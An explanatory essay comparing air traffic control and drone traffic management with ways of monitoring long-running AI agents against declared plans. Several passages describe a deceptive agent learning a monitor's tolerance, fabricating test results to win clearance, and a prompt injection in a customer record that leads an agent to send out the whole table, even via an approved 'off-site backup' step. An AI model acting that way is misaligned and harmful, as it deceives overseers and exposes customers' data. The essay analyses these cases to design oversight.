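# Requiring AI agents to declare their plans and monitoring whether they keep to them

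## What does it mean to hold an agent to a declared plan?

Before an airliner departs, its operator files a flight plan. Air traffic controllers respond with a clearance, which is permission to fly a stated route or height and may differ from what the operator requested. They then watch for the aircraft straying from it. More generally, holding an actor to a *declared plan* means that the actor states in advance what it intends to do, someone with authority accepts or changes that statement, and an observer checks the actor's behaviour against it. The same could be done with AI agents, the software systems to which companies now give work that lasts hours or days, but how much of what works for aircraft would carry over is an open question.

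### Long-running agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop. A large language model (the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots) plans how to make progress on a task, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result, and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. A *long-running agent* repeats this loop many times over hours or days, with little human input.

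Words like "plan" and "intend" are shorthand here. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces output one would associate with planning if a person had produced it. This is enough for the scheme, which compares the text of the declared plan with a record of the agent's actions and requires no claim about what happens inside the model.

The harness can also pause the loop at checkpoints until a person approves the next action. This is a reasonable way to supervise a task of ten actions. But suppose an agent acts once every twenty seconds for two days. A reviewer who spent thirty seconds on each of its 8,640 actions would need 72 hours, compared with 48 for the job itself. These rates are made up, but slower ones don't help much. At one action a minute, the reviewer would still need 24 hours, or three working days.

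Tasks are getting longer, too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human experts' working time, that an agent should complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. (The agent may need more or less time than the expert.) In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours of software work, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, against about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time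 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable. They say that most current agent products lack the means a person would need to check the work, and that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to check it. Their position paper draws on research into automation more broadly, so it does not estimate how quickly people supervising agents lose those skills.

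If nobody can review every action an agent takes, one way to choose which to review is to pick those that don't match its declared plan.

### Declare, approve, observe, compare, respond

Suppose a company gives an agent from six on Friday evening until six on Sunday evening to move its customer database to a new system. The website and the billing software run on the old database until the agent switches them over on Sunday. The job requires the agent to hold credentials for both systems. This is an easy case for the scheme because much of the work can be checked, for example by counting the records in each system. A task like "find us a better supplier" would be harder both to declare and to check.

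The actor first *declares* its plan. The airliner files a route with a cruising level and times. The database agent lists its steps: copy the records, compare the two copies, lock the old database on Sunday so that nobody changes it during the move, and switch the website and billing to the new one. It also declares an *operating envelope*, the limits it will stay within whatever steps it takes. It will use only the two named databases, handle only customer records, spend no more than $2,000 on computing and finish by the Sunday deadline. Its declared fallback, if it can't finish, is to leave the old system in service and stop.

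Next, somebody approves the plan. *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2003) describes how air traffic controllers issue clearances that they have judged free of conflict for some period ahead. For an AI agent, the approver might be a person or a program. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to fetch a finance report, summarise it and write the summary into a draft. Before the first action, software evaluates the whole plan. It confirms that the agent has the two capabilities the plan requires, then applies a rule that no session may both read finance documents and write to a folder shared outside the company. The draft folder is private, so the plan goes ahead. Approving a whole plan can catch problems that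 approving each step separately could miss, because actions such as reading the report and writing to a shared folder can be harmless individually but harmful in combination.

Approval may also change the plan. Say the company's database manager sees that billing runs at noon on Sunday and moves the switchover from noon to four o'clock. The agent is then held to the four o'clock version. Aviation research calls the version in force at a given moment the *conformance basis*. *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2002) identifies it as typically the set of clearances active at the time. An observer who compares behaviour with an outdated version will raise alarms about an agent that is following its current plan.

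Controllers *observe* an airliner by radar and, increasingly, by the position reports that the aircraft itself broadcasts. For an agent, the equivalent is the action record, a log of every tool call and its result. If the model could edit this log, comparing it with the plan would only test one of the agent's statements against another. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) therefore reads from a store where software can add entries but any later tampering would show.

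To *compare* an agent's behaviour with its plan, one needs a tolerance. No aircraft flies its assigned path exactly, so Reynolds and Hansman (2003) draw a region around the path, wide enough to contain the normal variation of a conforming aircraft and narrow enough to reveal a straying one in time. A *deviation* is a difference between observed and declared behaviour that exceeds the tolerance. The database agent stays within tolerance if it retries a failed copy three times, but it deviates if it opens the payroll database. Many cases fall between these two, and nobody has an equivalent of the nautical mile for measuring how far they depart from the plan. This is probably the hardest part of applying the scheme to AI agents.

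Finally, somebody *responds* to a deviation. A controller calls the pilot and gets the aircraft back on its route, or moves other aircraft out of its way. Unlike an airliner, an agent can be paused. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* can pause the agent, undo its work or call a person when it detects a violation. But pausing an agent halfway through the Sunday switchover could leave the website on one database and billing on the other.

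### Permissions, finished work and written reasoning

Holding an agent to a declared plan differs from access control, which companies already use to limit what software may do. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual form of access control for agents. A monitor suspends each tool call, works out the state that the call would produce, and allows or blocks it according to a set policy. The decision doesn't depend on what the agent declared beforehand. In the database case, the agent needs permission to lock the old database on Sunday. An ordinary access rule would therefore also let it lock the database on Friday night, while the website still depends on it. Comparing the agent's actions with its plan would flag the early lock at once.

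*Soteria* (2026), a system for controlling agents built on language models, uses both a plan and rules. Software first tries to verify that the plan satisfies a set of policy specifications. A monitor then checks each tool call against those specifications and against the conditions that must hold before and after the tool runs. If the plan has been fully verified, a blocked call means that the agent has left the plan. But an agent could also leave its plan without breaking any rule, and the monitor would not block it. *Soteria* therefore gives strong assurance that the agent follows the rules, but much less that it follows the plan. A sensible company would want rules as well as a plan, because a tired manager can approve a bad plan, but a rule against sending customer records outside the company would still apply.

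Reviewing finished work is a related practice. It catches many problems and may be enough for many tasks. But it happens after the agent has acted, when some harms, such as customer records leaving the company, can't be undone. It can also miss steps that leave no trace in the finished work. A reviewer who finds every record in the new database may never learn that the agent made an extra copy while moving them.

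Overseers can also read a model's reasoning, the text that many models generate before they act. This text changes from minute to minute and nobody has agreed to it, whereas a declared plan stays fixed until someone records a change. Reading the reasoning helps only to the extent that it reflects what drives the model's actions. Comparing actions with a plan doesn't require this, but it does require an agent that normally acts as it declared, because otherwise every job would set off alarms.

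### Three purposes of a plan

The comparison between AI agents and air traffic has so far been more a figure of speech than a worked-out proposal. Chace (2026), in *We're flying blind on agents*, complains of a growing fleet with no air traffic control, but the column's argument is about tracking. AI laboratories and cloud providers each see some of the agents in use, market analysts see only the market for them, and no independent party combines the three views. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares agents to ships instead, and calls for an equivalent of navigation rules, tracking and collision avoidance. The most literal version is *ATC (Air Traffic Control)*, a software specification for agents that work on the same codebase. Each change to the code has a "flight plan" of milestones, and a "tower" decides when to merge the change into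 the main version. None of these is evidence that declared plans would keep an AI agent in check. The comparison is a hypothesis, and testing it requires being clear about what the plans are for, because they can serve at least three purposes.

One is coordination, because others can plan around an actor whose plan they know. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental software that simulates the next hour of traffic from the aircraft's positions and flight plans, then looks for clearances that keep everyone apart. It also simulates fifteen minutes of lost contact, assuming the aircraft carry on with their last clearance. All of this depends on aircraft behaving as expected. In the database case, the billing team can run its noon job on Sunday because it knows the switchover comes at four.

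Another is error detection, where the actor is trying to follow the plan and fails. Reynolds and Hansman, in both their paper and their later report, treat aircraft monitoring as a branch of fault detection, the family of methods a hospital monitor uses to raise an alarm when a patient's heart rate leaves its normal range. The database agent might mistake a test copy for the live system and start writing to the wrong one. Comparing its actions with the plan should catch this quickly.

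The third is detecting misconduct, in which the actor departs from what it was supposed to do because it, or someone steering it, has another aim. The 2003 report by Reynolds and Hansman gives the security threat from deviant aircraft as one reason for better monitoring. An AI agent's misconduct might begin with a prompt injection, such as text hidden in a customer's record that makes the agent send the whole table to an outside address.

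Aviation's record is mostly evidence for the first purpose, coordination, and gives little support for the third, catching deceivers. Coordination works when the parties want it to work. Pilots who leave their assigned route endanger themselves as well as everyone nearby, so they have good reason to file an honest plan and keep to it. Safe flights are also weak evidence that monitoring catches deceivers, because hardly any flights carried one. If one flight in a million had a crew intent on harm and monitoring missed every such crew, 99.9999% of flights would still pass without that kind of trouble.

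A deceptive agent can also adapt to the check, whereas a fault cannot. It can learn the tolerance and stay within it. The design in the *ATC (Air Traffic Control)* specification is adequate for coordination, such as putting changes in a sensible order, but weak against deception. The tower confirms that the agent has reported every milestone as passed, but the agent runs the tests and supplies the evidence, so an agent that invented its test results could get the same clearance.

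Success at error detection is somewhat better evidence, because comparing the agent's actions with its plan will also catch a clumsy or late departure, whatever the motive. Whether the comparison catches misconduct depends largely on when the misconduct starts. If the database agent files an honest plan on Friday and the hidden text begins to influence it on Saturday, the transfer to an outside address will conflict with the plan. If the hidden text reached the agent before it wrote the plan, the plan may include a step called "off-site backup". If the manager approves that step, the agent can send away every customer record without deviating from the plan.

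## How does air traffic control notice that an aircraft has left its plan?

Either a controller sees on the radar display that an aircraft isn't where it should be, or software compares its track with a stored route and flags the difference. Both methods require people on the ground to know where the aircraft should be, which can be difficult because the plan often changes between the airline's office and the destination.

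### From filed plan to radar track

Before a hypothetical flight from Oslo to Vienna, the airline files a plan that gives the route as a series of fixes (named points with published coordinates), along with a cruising level, a speed, an expected flying time and how long the fuel will last. In this example, the route runs from fix A to fix B, then turns there towards fix C, all at 37,000 feet.

A flight plan is legally a request. A controlled flight needs a clearance before it starts, and the operator asks for one by submitting a flight plan, according to *Endringer SERA 2025*, in which Norway's aviation authority, Luftfartstilsynet, sets out the May 2025 changes to European flight rules. In this example, another aircraft already has 37,000 feet, so the controller clears the flight at 35,000 instead. The crew read the clearance back so that the controller can catch a mishearing. If the clearance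 doesn't suit them, they can say so, and the controller will amend it if practicable.

Once the aircraft is in the air, its transponder answers radar signals with a four-digit code and the aircraft's height. Software on the ground uses the code to match the radar track to the stored flight plan, so the controller sees a labelled flight. An hour later traffic is light, and the controller tells the crew to skip B and fly straight from A to C. The crew turn towards C, and the controller enters the new route into the system.

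The flight is now 2,000 feet below its filed level and some miles to the side of its filed route, but nothing is wrong, because it is following its clearance. It would be much more worrying if the crew turned at B and climbed to 37,000 feet, as the airline had declared, because the controller has arranged the other traffic around the clearance. The clearance serves as the conformance basis because it has been checked against the other flights, whereas the filed plan records what the operator wanted before that check.

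According to Luftfartstilsynet, under European rules a controller may use the phrase "cleared flight planned route" only when the route is identical to the filed one, and may not use it when changing an existing clearance. After one change, a pilot and a controller could mean different routes by "the flight plan".

Crews do part of the monitoring themselves. If they find they have drifted off track, they must turn back towards it at once. They must also tell the controllers if their cruising speed differs from the plan by 10 knots or more, or if their estimate for the next reporting point changes by more than two minutes. Some aircraft send such reports automatically whenever a value passes an agreed threshold. These measures don't replace radar, which can reveal a drift that the crew haven't noticed.

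### When the radio fails

Controllers can keep aircraft apart by changing their clearances, but this works only while the crews can hear them. When a radio fails, the controller can't ask what the aircraft will do next but still has to know. The rulebook contains the declared fallback for this case, so crews don't have to write their own.

Suppose the Oslo flight loses radio contact halfway between A and C. Under the European rule that Luftfartstilsynet reproduces, the crew first try other frequencies, other control units, other aircraft and a mobile phone. If none of these works, they set the transponder to 7600, the code for lost radio contact. For the next 20 minutes they keep the last speed and level a controller assigned, so the aircraft stays at 35,000 feet. They then change to the level and speed in the filed plan, as amended by any later messages, and climb to 37,000 feet. Throughout,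 they follow the last route they received and acknowledged, which takes them straight to C and not back to B. They begin the descent as close as possible to the last approach time they acknowledged or, if they have none, to their estimated time of arrival.

Controllers must assume that the silent aircraft is following this procedure, so they can keep 35,000 feet clear ahead of it and have 37,000 ready for the twentieth minute. They can also check whether the crew can still hear them but cannot reply, by instructing the crew to make a particular manoeuvre and watching for it on radar. Controllers may not normally broadcast new clearances in the hope that somebody is listening. The rule gives no reason, but a likely one is that controllers would not know whether the crew was following the old clearance or the new one.

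The American rule gives the filed plan even less weight. Under eCFR's *IFR operations*, the section of US federal regulations on radio failure during instrument flight, the pilot follows the route in the last clearance. If controllers were steering the aircraft by headings when the radio failed, the pilot flies directly to the fix, route or airway they were steering it towards. Without an assigned route, the pilot takes the one controllers had said to expect, and uses the filed route only if there is none of these. For height, the pilot takes the highest of the last assigned level, the minimum safe level for that stretch, and any level controllers had said to expect. FAA's *Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, confirms that controllers will assume the pilot is doing this. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, quotes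 the worldwide rule for airspace without radar. After 20 minutes, the aircraft takes its level and speed from the filed plan but its route from the current plan.

A silent aircraft is safer following these rules because everyone can predict its route. This is true even when a crew with a good view of the weather might think of a better one.

The fallback works only if the crew and the controller expect the same one, and in Europe they may not. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the UK declined to adopt the European change. In British airspace, a silent aircraft holds its last level and speed for seven minutes, rather than the 20 in the European rule. If a crew followed the European rule there by mistake, the controller would expect the aircraft to start changing level 13 minutes before it did, which is almost 100 nautical miles of flying at 450 knots. The UK regulator considers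 its existing guidance enough to prevent any added risk, but it warned controllers to watch for the mistake.

Agreeing on a fallback for radio failure has also been slow. EASA's *Regular update of the SERA regulatory framework* (2022), a proposal from the EU's aviation safety agency, says that European law required common procedures by the end of 2017. Comments on the agency's first draft differed so much that it put the work on hold, and the rule took effect more than seven years after the deadline. FlightGlobal reports that new worldwide procedures are expected in November 2028.

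One part of the European change shows that monitoring can fail even when the crew flies correctly. A crew that has lost radio contact and meets clear weather may choose to stay in it and land at the nearest suitable airport, but a controller couldn't tell from code 7600 whether the crew had chosen to do so. The new rule therefore gives crews who choose to land early a separate code, 7601. EASA noted that existing ground systems recognise 7600 and keep the aircraft's radar track linked to its flight plan, but a system not yet adapted for 7601 would lose that link on receiving the new code and display only the raw track. The agency judged that such cases would be very rare and that controllers could restore the link by hand until the systems were updated.

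### The layers on either side

Watching for departures from a clearance is part of the second of aviation's three layers of protection against collisions. The first is advance planning. Hours before departure, traffic managers use the filed plans to count how many aircraft will enter each block of airspace, and they hold flights on the ground if the number is too high. The filed plan matters most here, even though a clearance will later override it. (In drone traffic systems, declared volumes of airspace do more of the work of keeping flights apart.)

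In the second layer, controllers keep aircraft separated. For cruising aircraft tracked by radar, the minimum is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers look for conflicts between the paths that aircraft should follow, so their calculations become unreliable when an aircraft takes a different path.

The third layer is a collision avoidance system on board the aircraft. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will come too close, and if necessary instructs the crew to climb or descend. Crews follow its instruction even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. Because it does not use flight plans or clearances, it still works when the clearance was wrong, when the controller was looking elsewhere, or when a crew had to abandon the clearance at once. In Luftfartstilsynet's example of the last case, a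 crew that loses cabin pressure descends first and explains when it can, watching for other traffic out of the window and on the collision avoidance display. Nearby crews who hear of the descent should normally continue on their current clearances, which keeps at least their own movements predictable.

Aviation's safety record therefore comes from all three layers, not only from declared plans. A system that copied only the plan and the monitoring would leave out the layer that works when the plan is wrong.

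### Why an alert goes off

A controller with a dozen aircraft on the display can't remember every route, so software helps check for deviations. SKYbrary's *Route Adherence Monitoring (RAM)*, an entry in an online aviation safety library, describes a tool that compares each aircraft's track with its stored route. If the two diverge, a short code such as "DEV" appears in the aircraft's label, usually in yellow, orange or red. The code is meant to give the controller time to act before the aircraft turns towards another aircraft, restricted airspace or high ground.

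A similar tool compares the aircraft's height with its cleared level. It can raise an alert only once the aircraft has strayed vertically, but some transponders transmit the level the crew have selected on the autopilot, which allows an earlier check. If the controller clears a climb to 35,000 feet and the crew select 36,000, software can flag the mismatch while the aircraft is still thousands of feet below both levels. According to SKYbrary, both level checks depend on equipment on board, whereas the route check covers any aircraft whose radar track has a flight plan attached.

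An alert means that the track and the stored route differ, not necessarily that the pilot has done anything wrong, and SKYbrary advises controllers to identify the cause before they act. Only one of the six causes it lists is a pilot's error, in which a crew accepts a clearance meant for another aircraft with a similar callsign. Another is a justified departure from the route to avoid bad weather. European rules require a crew avoiding weather to ask for a clearance and to report when they are back on their route, so the stored route should change along with the real one.

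In the remaining four cases the crew are doing what they should, and the fault lies on the ground:

- The controller gives the crew a new route but, perhaps because of workload, doesn't enter it into the system.
- The airline sends a change to its plan, but the message never reaches the control unit, which goes on using the old plan.
- The software fails to update the route automatically.
- The controller enters a new route but never passes it to the crew. This can happen when two controllers share a block of airspace and one of them changes the route while the other, who talks to the pilots, is busy.

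In the first three, the ground system holds an outdated plan. In the last, the stored plan is newer than the one the crew are following, which has the same effect on the display. SKYbrary doesn't claim that the list is complete. The list also doesn't show how often each cause occurs, so it isn't evidence that two thirds of alerts are the ground's fault. Still, it suggests that a monitoring system needs a reliable way to record changes to the plan at least as much as a clever way to detect deviations.

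An outdated stored route causes problems even when the aircraft is flying correctly, because other software relies on it. According to SKYbrary, the tool that looks for conflicts further ahead will raise false alarms and miss real conflicts. The arrival times that one control unit passes to the next will be wrong. The display may also dim the label of an aircraft that is about to enter the controller's airspace, because the stored route leads somewhere else.

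### What controllers made of better monitoring

SESAR, the EU's programme for modernising air traffic control, spent several years trying to improve these tools. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) describes prototypes that controllers used in three validation exercises, two covering cruising traffic and one the busy airspace around airports. The prototypes added an alert for aircraft that don't follow an assigned heading, a comparison between the autopilot's settings and the clearance the controller had entered, and a better prediction of climbs and descents based on the aircraft's actual rate.

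Controllers reported that the alerts improved their awareness of the traffic by showing them when a pilot made a wrong manoeuvre. They said they needed this help because, when an aircraft turned inside their airspace, they often had to call up its route on the display to tell whether the turn was planned. The problem was worst in free-route airspace, where controllers can't learn the usual routes by heart because airlines choose their own paths instead of following fixed airways. They thought monitoring should be mandatory there.

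SESAR Joint Undertaking also estimates that the tools increase capacity in the airspace around airports by at least 5% and reduce workload by at least 9.53%. The decimal places suggest too much precision, because these are a development programme's estimates rather than measurements from years of live traffic. The controllers' accounts are better evidence that the tools are useful, but they don't show how many deviations the tools catch.

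False alerts were the main complaint, and most of the recommendations deal with them. One is to add a confirmation time, so that an alert appears only after a difference has lasted for some seconds. Without this delay, the software would flag every crew that had heard a new heading but not yet begun to turn. A related method, hysteresis, uses separate thresholds for starting and ending an alert. An alert might start when the aircraft is one mile off the route and end only when it is back within 0.8 miles, which stops the label from flickering when the aircraft flies close to the limit.

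Waiting to raise an alert gives an aircraft time to stray further. At 300 knots it covers more than 0.8 nautical miles in ten seconds. The project therefore called for an instant alert for gross errors, such as when an aircraft turns the wrong way or descends when it should climb. This seems right, since a small difference may well disappear by itself, but a turn in the wrong direction hardly ever does.

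Another recommendation was to investigate letting controllers acknowledge an alert and silence it once they know the cause. The acknowledgement ought to apply only to that particular deviation, not to the whole flight, because the aircraft could deviate again for a different reason. The project also recommended giving the system the clearances that control units have already agreed between themselves, and improving the prediction of where each aircraft should be. These two measures are the most attractive because they prevent false alerts, whereas confirmation time and acknowledgement only suppress them and may suppress some real ones too.

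### Measuring the difference

In their 2003 report, Reynolds and Hansman found that most monitoring tools simply set a limit on the distance from the assigned path, often with little explanation for the choice. A single limit works poorly for a mixed fleet. On the same stretch of route, a Boeing 737-200 of 1960s design strayed more than 2.5 nautical miles from its path, while a 1990s Airbus A320 stayed within 0.4. A limit wide enough for the Boeing would let the Airbus stray to six times its normal distance before anyone noticed.

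Aviation partly solves this problem by specifying how accurately aircraft must navigate in each airspace. An aircraft that meets a requirement of one nautical mile stays within that distance of its path at least 95% of the time. Typical requirements are 12 nautical miles over oceans, two for cruising over land, one near airports and 0.3 on approach. The monitor can then use the requirement as its tolerance, whatever equipment the aircraft carries.

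Distance from the path is also slow to reveal a problem. To turn, an aircraft first banks. The bank then changes its direction, and the change of direction gradually carries it to a different place. If it fails to turn, its position is the last thing to look wrong. Reynolds and Hansman, in their paper of 2002, therefore proposed combining several quantities into one number, the *conformance residual*:

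CR = (1/n) × the sum, over n observed quantities, of |observed − expected| / tolerance

The expected values come from a simple model of an aircraft that follows its clearance perfectly. Dividing each difference by its tolerance puts miles and degrees on the same scale, and dividing the total by n gives an average. An alert goes off when the result exceeds 1.

The tolerances were 0.5 nautical miles for position, 5 degrees for track angle (the direction of travel over the ground), 10 degrees for roll angle (how steeply the aircraft banks) and 10 degrees for target track (the direction the autopilot is steering towards). Suppose an aircraft is 0.3 nautical miles to the side of its path and its track is off by 4 degrees. The position contributes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the track 4/5 = 0.8. The average is 0.7, so there is no alert.

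An alarm threshold of exactly 1 is fairly strict, because a conforming aircraft stays within the tolerances only 95% of the time. An aircraft that only just meets the position requirement will be outside the tolerance for up to three minutes in every hour. If the monitor checked only position, each of those excursions would set off an alarm. Reynolds and Hansman present 1 as a suitable starting point and accept that a monitor may need a different threshold where the model or the tolerances are uncertain.

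To try the method out, they simulated an aircraft flying at 300 knots along a route with one bend in it. In one run it made the turn and its residual stayed below 1. In another it flew straight on. The time that the monitor took to notice depended heavily on what it could observe:

| Quantities in the residual | Delay after the turn should have begun | Distance flown in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 23 seconds | 1.9 nautical miles |
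| Position and track angle | 8 seconds | 0.7 nautical miles |
| Position, track angle and roll angle | 4 seconds | 0.3 nautical miles |
| Position and the autopilot's target track | within 1 second | under 0.1 nautical miles |

Roll angle and target track reveal a missed turn sooner than position and track angle do. The model aircraft turns at 1.5 degrees a second, so after seven seconds its track differs by about 10 degrees from that of a real aircraft that hasn't turned. That is twice the tolerance for track angle, so the average of the position and track-angle deviations, each divided by its tolerance, is about 1 even if position contributes nothing. A turn at that rate and speed needs a bank of about 22 degrees, so an aircraft with its wings level is more than two tolerances from the expected roll angle as soon as the turn is due. Target track reveals the missed turn even sooner, because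 it shows what the autopilot is about to do before the aircraft moves.

The improvement from 23 seconds to one comes from one simulated aircraft missing one turn. The simulation also gave the monitor the aircraft's state without the errors and delays of real surveillance. A rotating radar updates an aircraft's position once every several seconds, so a monitor that relied on it couldn't detect a missed turn within one second. The order of the four results should be more reliable than the times.

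### The price of noticing sooner

Quantities that react quickly to a missed turn also react to small disturbances. An aircraft's roll angle changes constantly as the autopilot corrects for them, while its position hardly changes. Reynolds and Hansman found that adding roll angle made the residual visibly noisier, which raises the risk of false alarms.

Raising the threshold reduces the noise problem but loses some of the time gained. With position and track angle, an alarm at 1 needs a track difference of roughly 10 degrees, which takes about seven seconds to build up. An alarm at 2 needs about 20 degrees and takes about 13 seconds. These figures ignore the small contribution from position and assume the aircraft turns at least that far. Whether the extra six seconds matter depends on what the aircraft might hit, since two aircraft approaching parallel runways have much less room for delay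 than one crossing an ocean.

The target track has a different weakness. It is a clean signal, but the monitor needs the exact time at which the turn should begin, and a pilot or flight computer may have good reasons to start a few seconds early or late. In a third run, Reynolds and Hansman had the aircraft turn 60 seconds late. The residual rose when the aircraft did not turn on time, then gradually fell as it came round. The roll angle produced two spikes, one when the aircraft should have banked and didn't, and another when it banked after the model had it flying straight, so the aircraft was penalized for correcting its mistake. They proposed giving the aircraft credit for making the correct maneuver at the wrong time, but left the method for later work. They also warned that the autopilot's targets may be difficult or expensive to obtain.

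Reynolds and Hansman found the same division more generally in their 2003 report, which used flight tests and recorded traffic as well as simulations. Better surveillance made monitoring more effective while aircraft flew straight, level and at constant speed. Turns, climbs and changes of speed were much harder to monitor, because it is less certain what the clearance requires at that moment and how the aircraft will carry it out. This is a problem because crews also have the most opportunity to make mistakes when they change course or level.

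Averaging can also hide a large error in one quantity. An aircraft might fly parallel to its route but 1.5 nautical miles to one side, perhaps because someone entered the wrong offset. Its position is off by three times the tolerance, but its track angle is correct, its wings are level, and its autopilot is set to the right direction. With all four quantities in the residual, the score is (3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75, which is too low to trigger an alert. A monitor that used only position would give a score of 3. Including the three correct quantities means that the alert appears when the aircraft is two nautical miles off its route instead of half a nautical mile.

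The formula allows for weights, so a designer could make position count for more. Reynolds and Hansman also suggest keeping the differences separate, as a vector, instead of combining them into one number. A monitor could then raise an alert if any difference passed its own limit, though this brings back false alarms. If each of four quantities is outside its tolerance 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will be outside about 19% of the time. A reasonable compromise might be to use the average for small differences and a wider limit on each quantity for large ones.

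The averaging problem would probably be worse for AI agents. An aircraft's position, direction and bank are physically connected, so a serious deviation soon shows up in several of them. But an agent can open a payroll database while its spending, its pace and the number of records it has copied stay as expected.

### Working out what the aircraft is doing instead

After an alert, the controller wants to know where the aircraft is heading and usually asks the pilot. Reynolds and Hansman propose that software could meanwhile narrow down the possibilities by testing other routes the same way it tested the cleared one.

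The software begins with a short list of things that an aircraft in this position might plausibly be doing, such as carrying straight on, or skipping the next fix and flying directly to the one after. The aircraft might also be repeating a mistake that other crews have made at this point, such as heading for a nearby fix with a similar name. The list can also include unlikely but immediately dangerous errors, such as flying into a very busy or sensitive area. The software runs a separate model for each possibility and calculates its residual. The route with the smallest residual is the best explanation so far. In the paper's example, the software dropped any route with a residual above 10.

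They applied this to the aircraft that turned 60 seconds late, using its position and track angle. The direct route to the final fix soon became implausible because the aircraft was flying towards the bend. The other three possibilities (the cleared route, straight on, and a known error) fitted about equally well until the turn was due. When the aircraft didn't turn, flying straight on became the best explanation. When it did turn, the residual for the cleared route fell again while the others rose, until only the cleared route remained plausible. A controller watching these scores would have seen the aircraft deviate and then make the turn late.

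The same method might help with the outdated plans on SKYbrary's list. Software could keep the filed route and each earlier clearance among the possibilities it tests. If an aircraft that appears to be deviating closely matches the previous clearance, the most likely explanation is that the crew never received the new one, and the controller would know to repeat it. This wouldn't help if a controller gave a new route by radio but didn't enter it into the system, because the system would have no copy to test.

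A method like this can choose only among the routes that somebody thought to include. Reynolds and Hansman accept that if none of them fits, the software has to widen its search or the controller has to find out another way. The method also can't tell two routes apart until they diverge. Before the turn was due, a crew intending to turn and a crew intending to fly straight on would have produced the same track and the same scores. Even afterwards, the residual shows which path the aircraft is following but not why, so it can't distinguish a distracted pilot who misses the turn from a hijacker who does the same.

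## How do drones coordinate through declared plans without a controller?

Each operator declares which blocks of airspace its drone will use and when. Software run by several competing companies checks that no two declarations overlap. If a drone leaves its blocks, software warns nearby operators, who decide for themselves what to do.

A controller can look after perhaps a dozen airliners because each has a crew to talk to. That won't work for large numbers of delivery and survey drones, many of which are controlled by software. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) sets out the American approach, in which operators and their service companies manage flights below 400 feet among themselves, under the regulator's rules. AI agents are more like these drones than like airliners, because they are numerous and automated, many different companies run them, and nobody is in a position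 to talk to each one.

### Volumes instead of routes

The companies can work together because they follow a common standard, *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548-21), published in 2021 by the international standards body ASTM. Under the standard, every drone operator works through a *service supplier*, a company whose software files the operator's plans and exchanges them with other suppliers.

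The plan is called an *operational intent*. It consists of one or more volumes of airspace, each with a start time (the earliest the drone might enter) and an end time (the latest it might leave). A drone delivering a parcel might declare a chain of four volumes along its path. One could be a corridor 800 metres long and 60 metres wide, between 50 and 80 metres above the ground, from 14:02 to 14:05. A drone surveying a field might declare a single volume over the whole field for half an hour, without specifying its path within it.

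The operator sizes the volumes to fit the drone's performance. The width allows for errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and in how closely it follows its path, and the times allow for wind and a late departure. Because the declaration includes the tolerance, drones in a mixed fleet don't have to share a single limit, and one that flies less accurately declares wider volumes. Monitoring then only requires checking whether the drone is inside its declared volumes, without anything like the conformance residual.

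Sharing volumes instead of routes also saves the other suppliers a lot of work. If operators shared only their routes, every supplier would need to know how accurately every type of drone flies. With volumes, only the operator's own supplier needs to know this, and the others only have to compare volumes.

### The check before take-off

Two operational intents conflict if a volume from one shares at least one point in space with a volume from the other and their time ranges overlap. Suppose a second operator plans to fly a drone across the parcel drone's corridor between 14:04 and 14:06. The plans conflict because both drones could be there from 14:04 to 14:05. If the second operator delays the crossing to 14:06, the plans no longer conflict, even though both drones will fly through the same space.

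To make this comparison, a supplier has to know which other suppliers have flights nearby. A shared discovery service stores the rough location of each plan and the contact details of the supplier that manages it. The supplier looks up the area, contacts the other suppliers and gets their full plans. The discovery service uses a coarse map, so it sometimes returns nearby plans that don't intersect the supplier's own, but it doesn't miss any that do.

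Every plan also carries a version number that changes whenever the plan does, so suppliers can confirm they all have the current version. This guards against the outdated plans that can set off alerts in air traffic control. It doesn't help when an operator changes its mind but doesn't file the change.

The overlap check finds conflicts but doesn't resolve them. The regulator can rank some flights, such as ambulance drones, above others, and lower-priority flights have to plan around them. For flights of equal priority, the regulator decides whether overlaps are acceptable. If they aren't, whichever flight was planned first keeps its airspace, and the other has to find another route or time.

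### Why not declare an enormous volume?

A large volume is easy to stay inside. If the parcel drone's operator doubled the corridor's width and height and reserved it for twice as long, the drone would hardly ever stray outside. But the corridor would take up eight times as much of the shared airspace, measured as volume multiplied by time (2 × 2 × 2), and other operators would have to fly around it or wait.

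ASTM intends operators to use the smallest volumes and times that still meet the safety target, and warns that larger ones could make the airspace less efficient. But operators have an incentive to declare more than they need, because they bear the consequences of every deviation from a tight corridor, while a loose one mostly burdens others. The first-come rule strengthens this incentive, since an operator who files an oversized plan early can keep competitors out of a useful area. The 2021 version of the standard sets no requirements for fair access and only requires suppliers to log information that could inform such requirements later.

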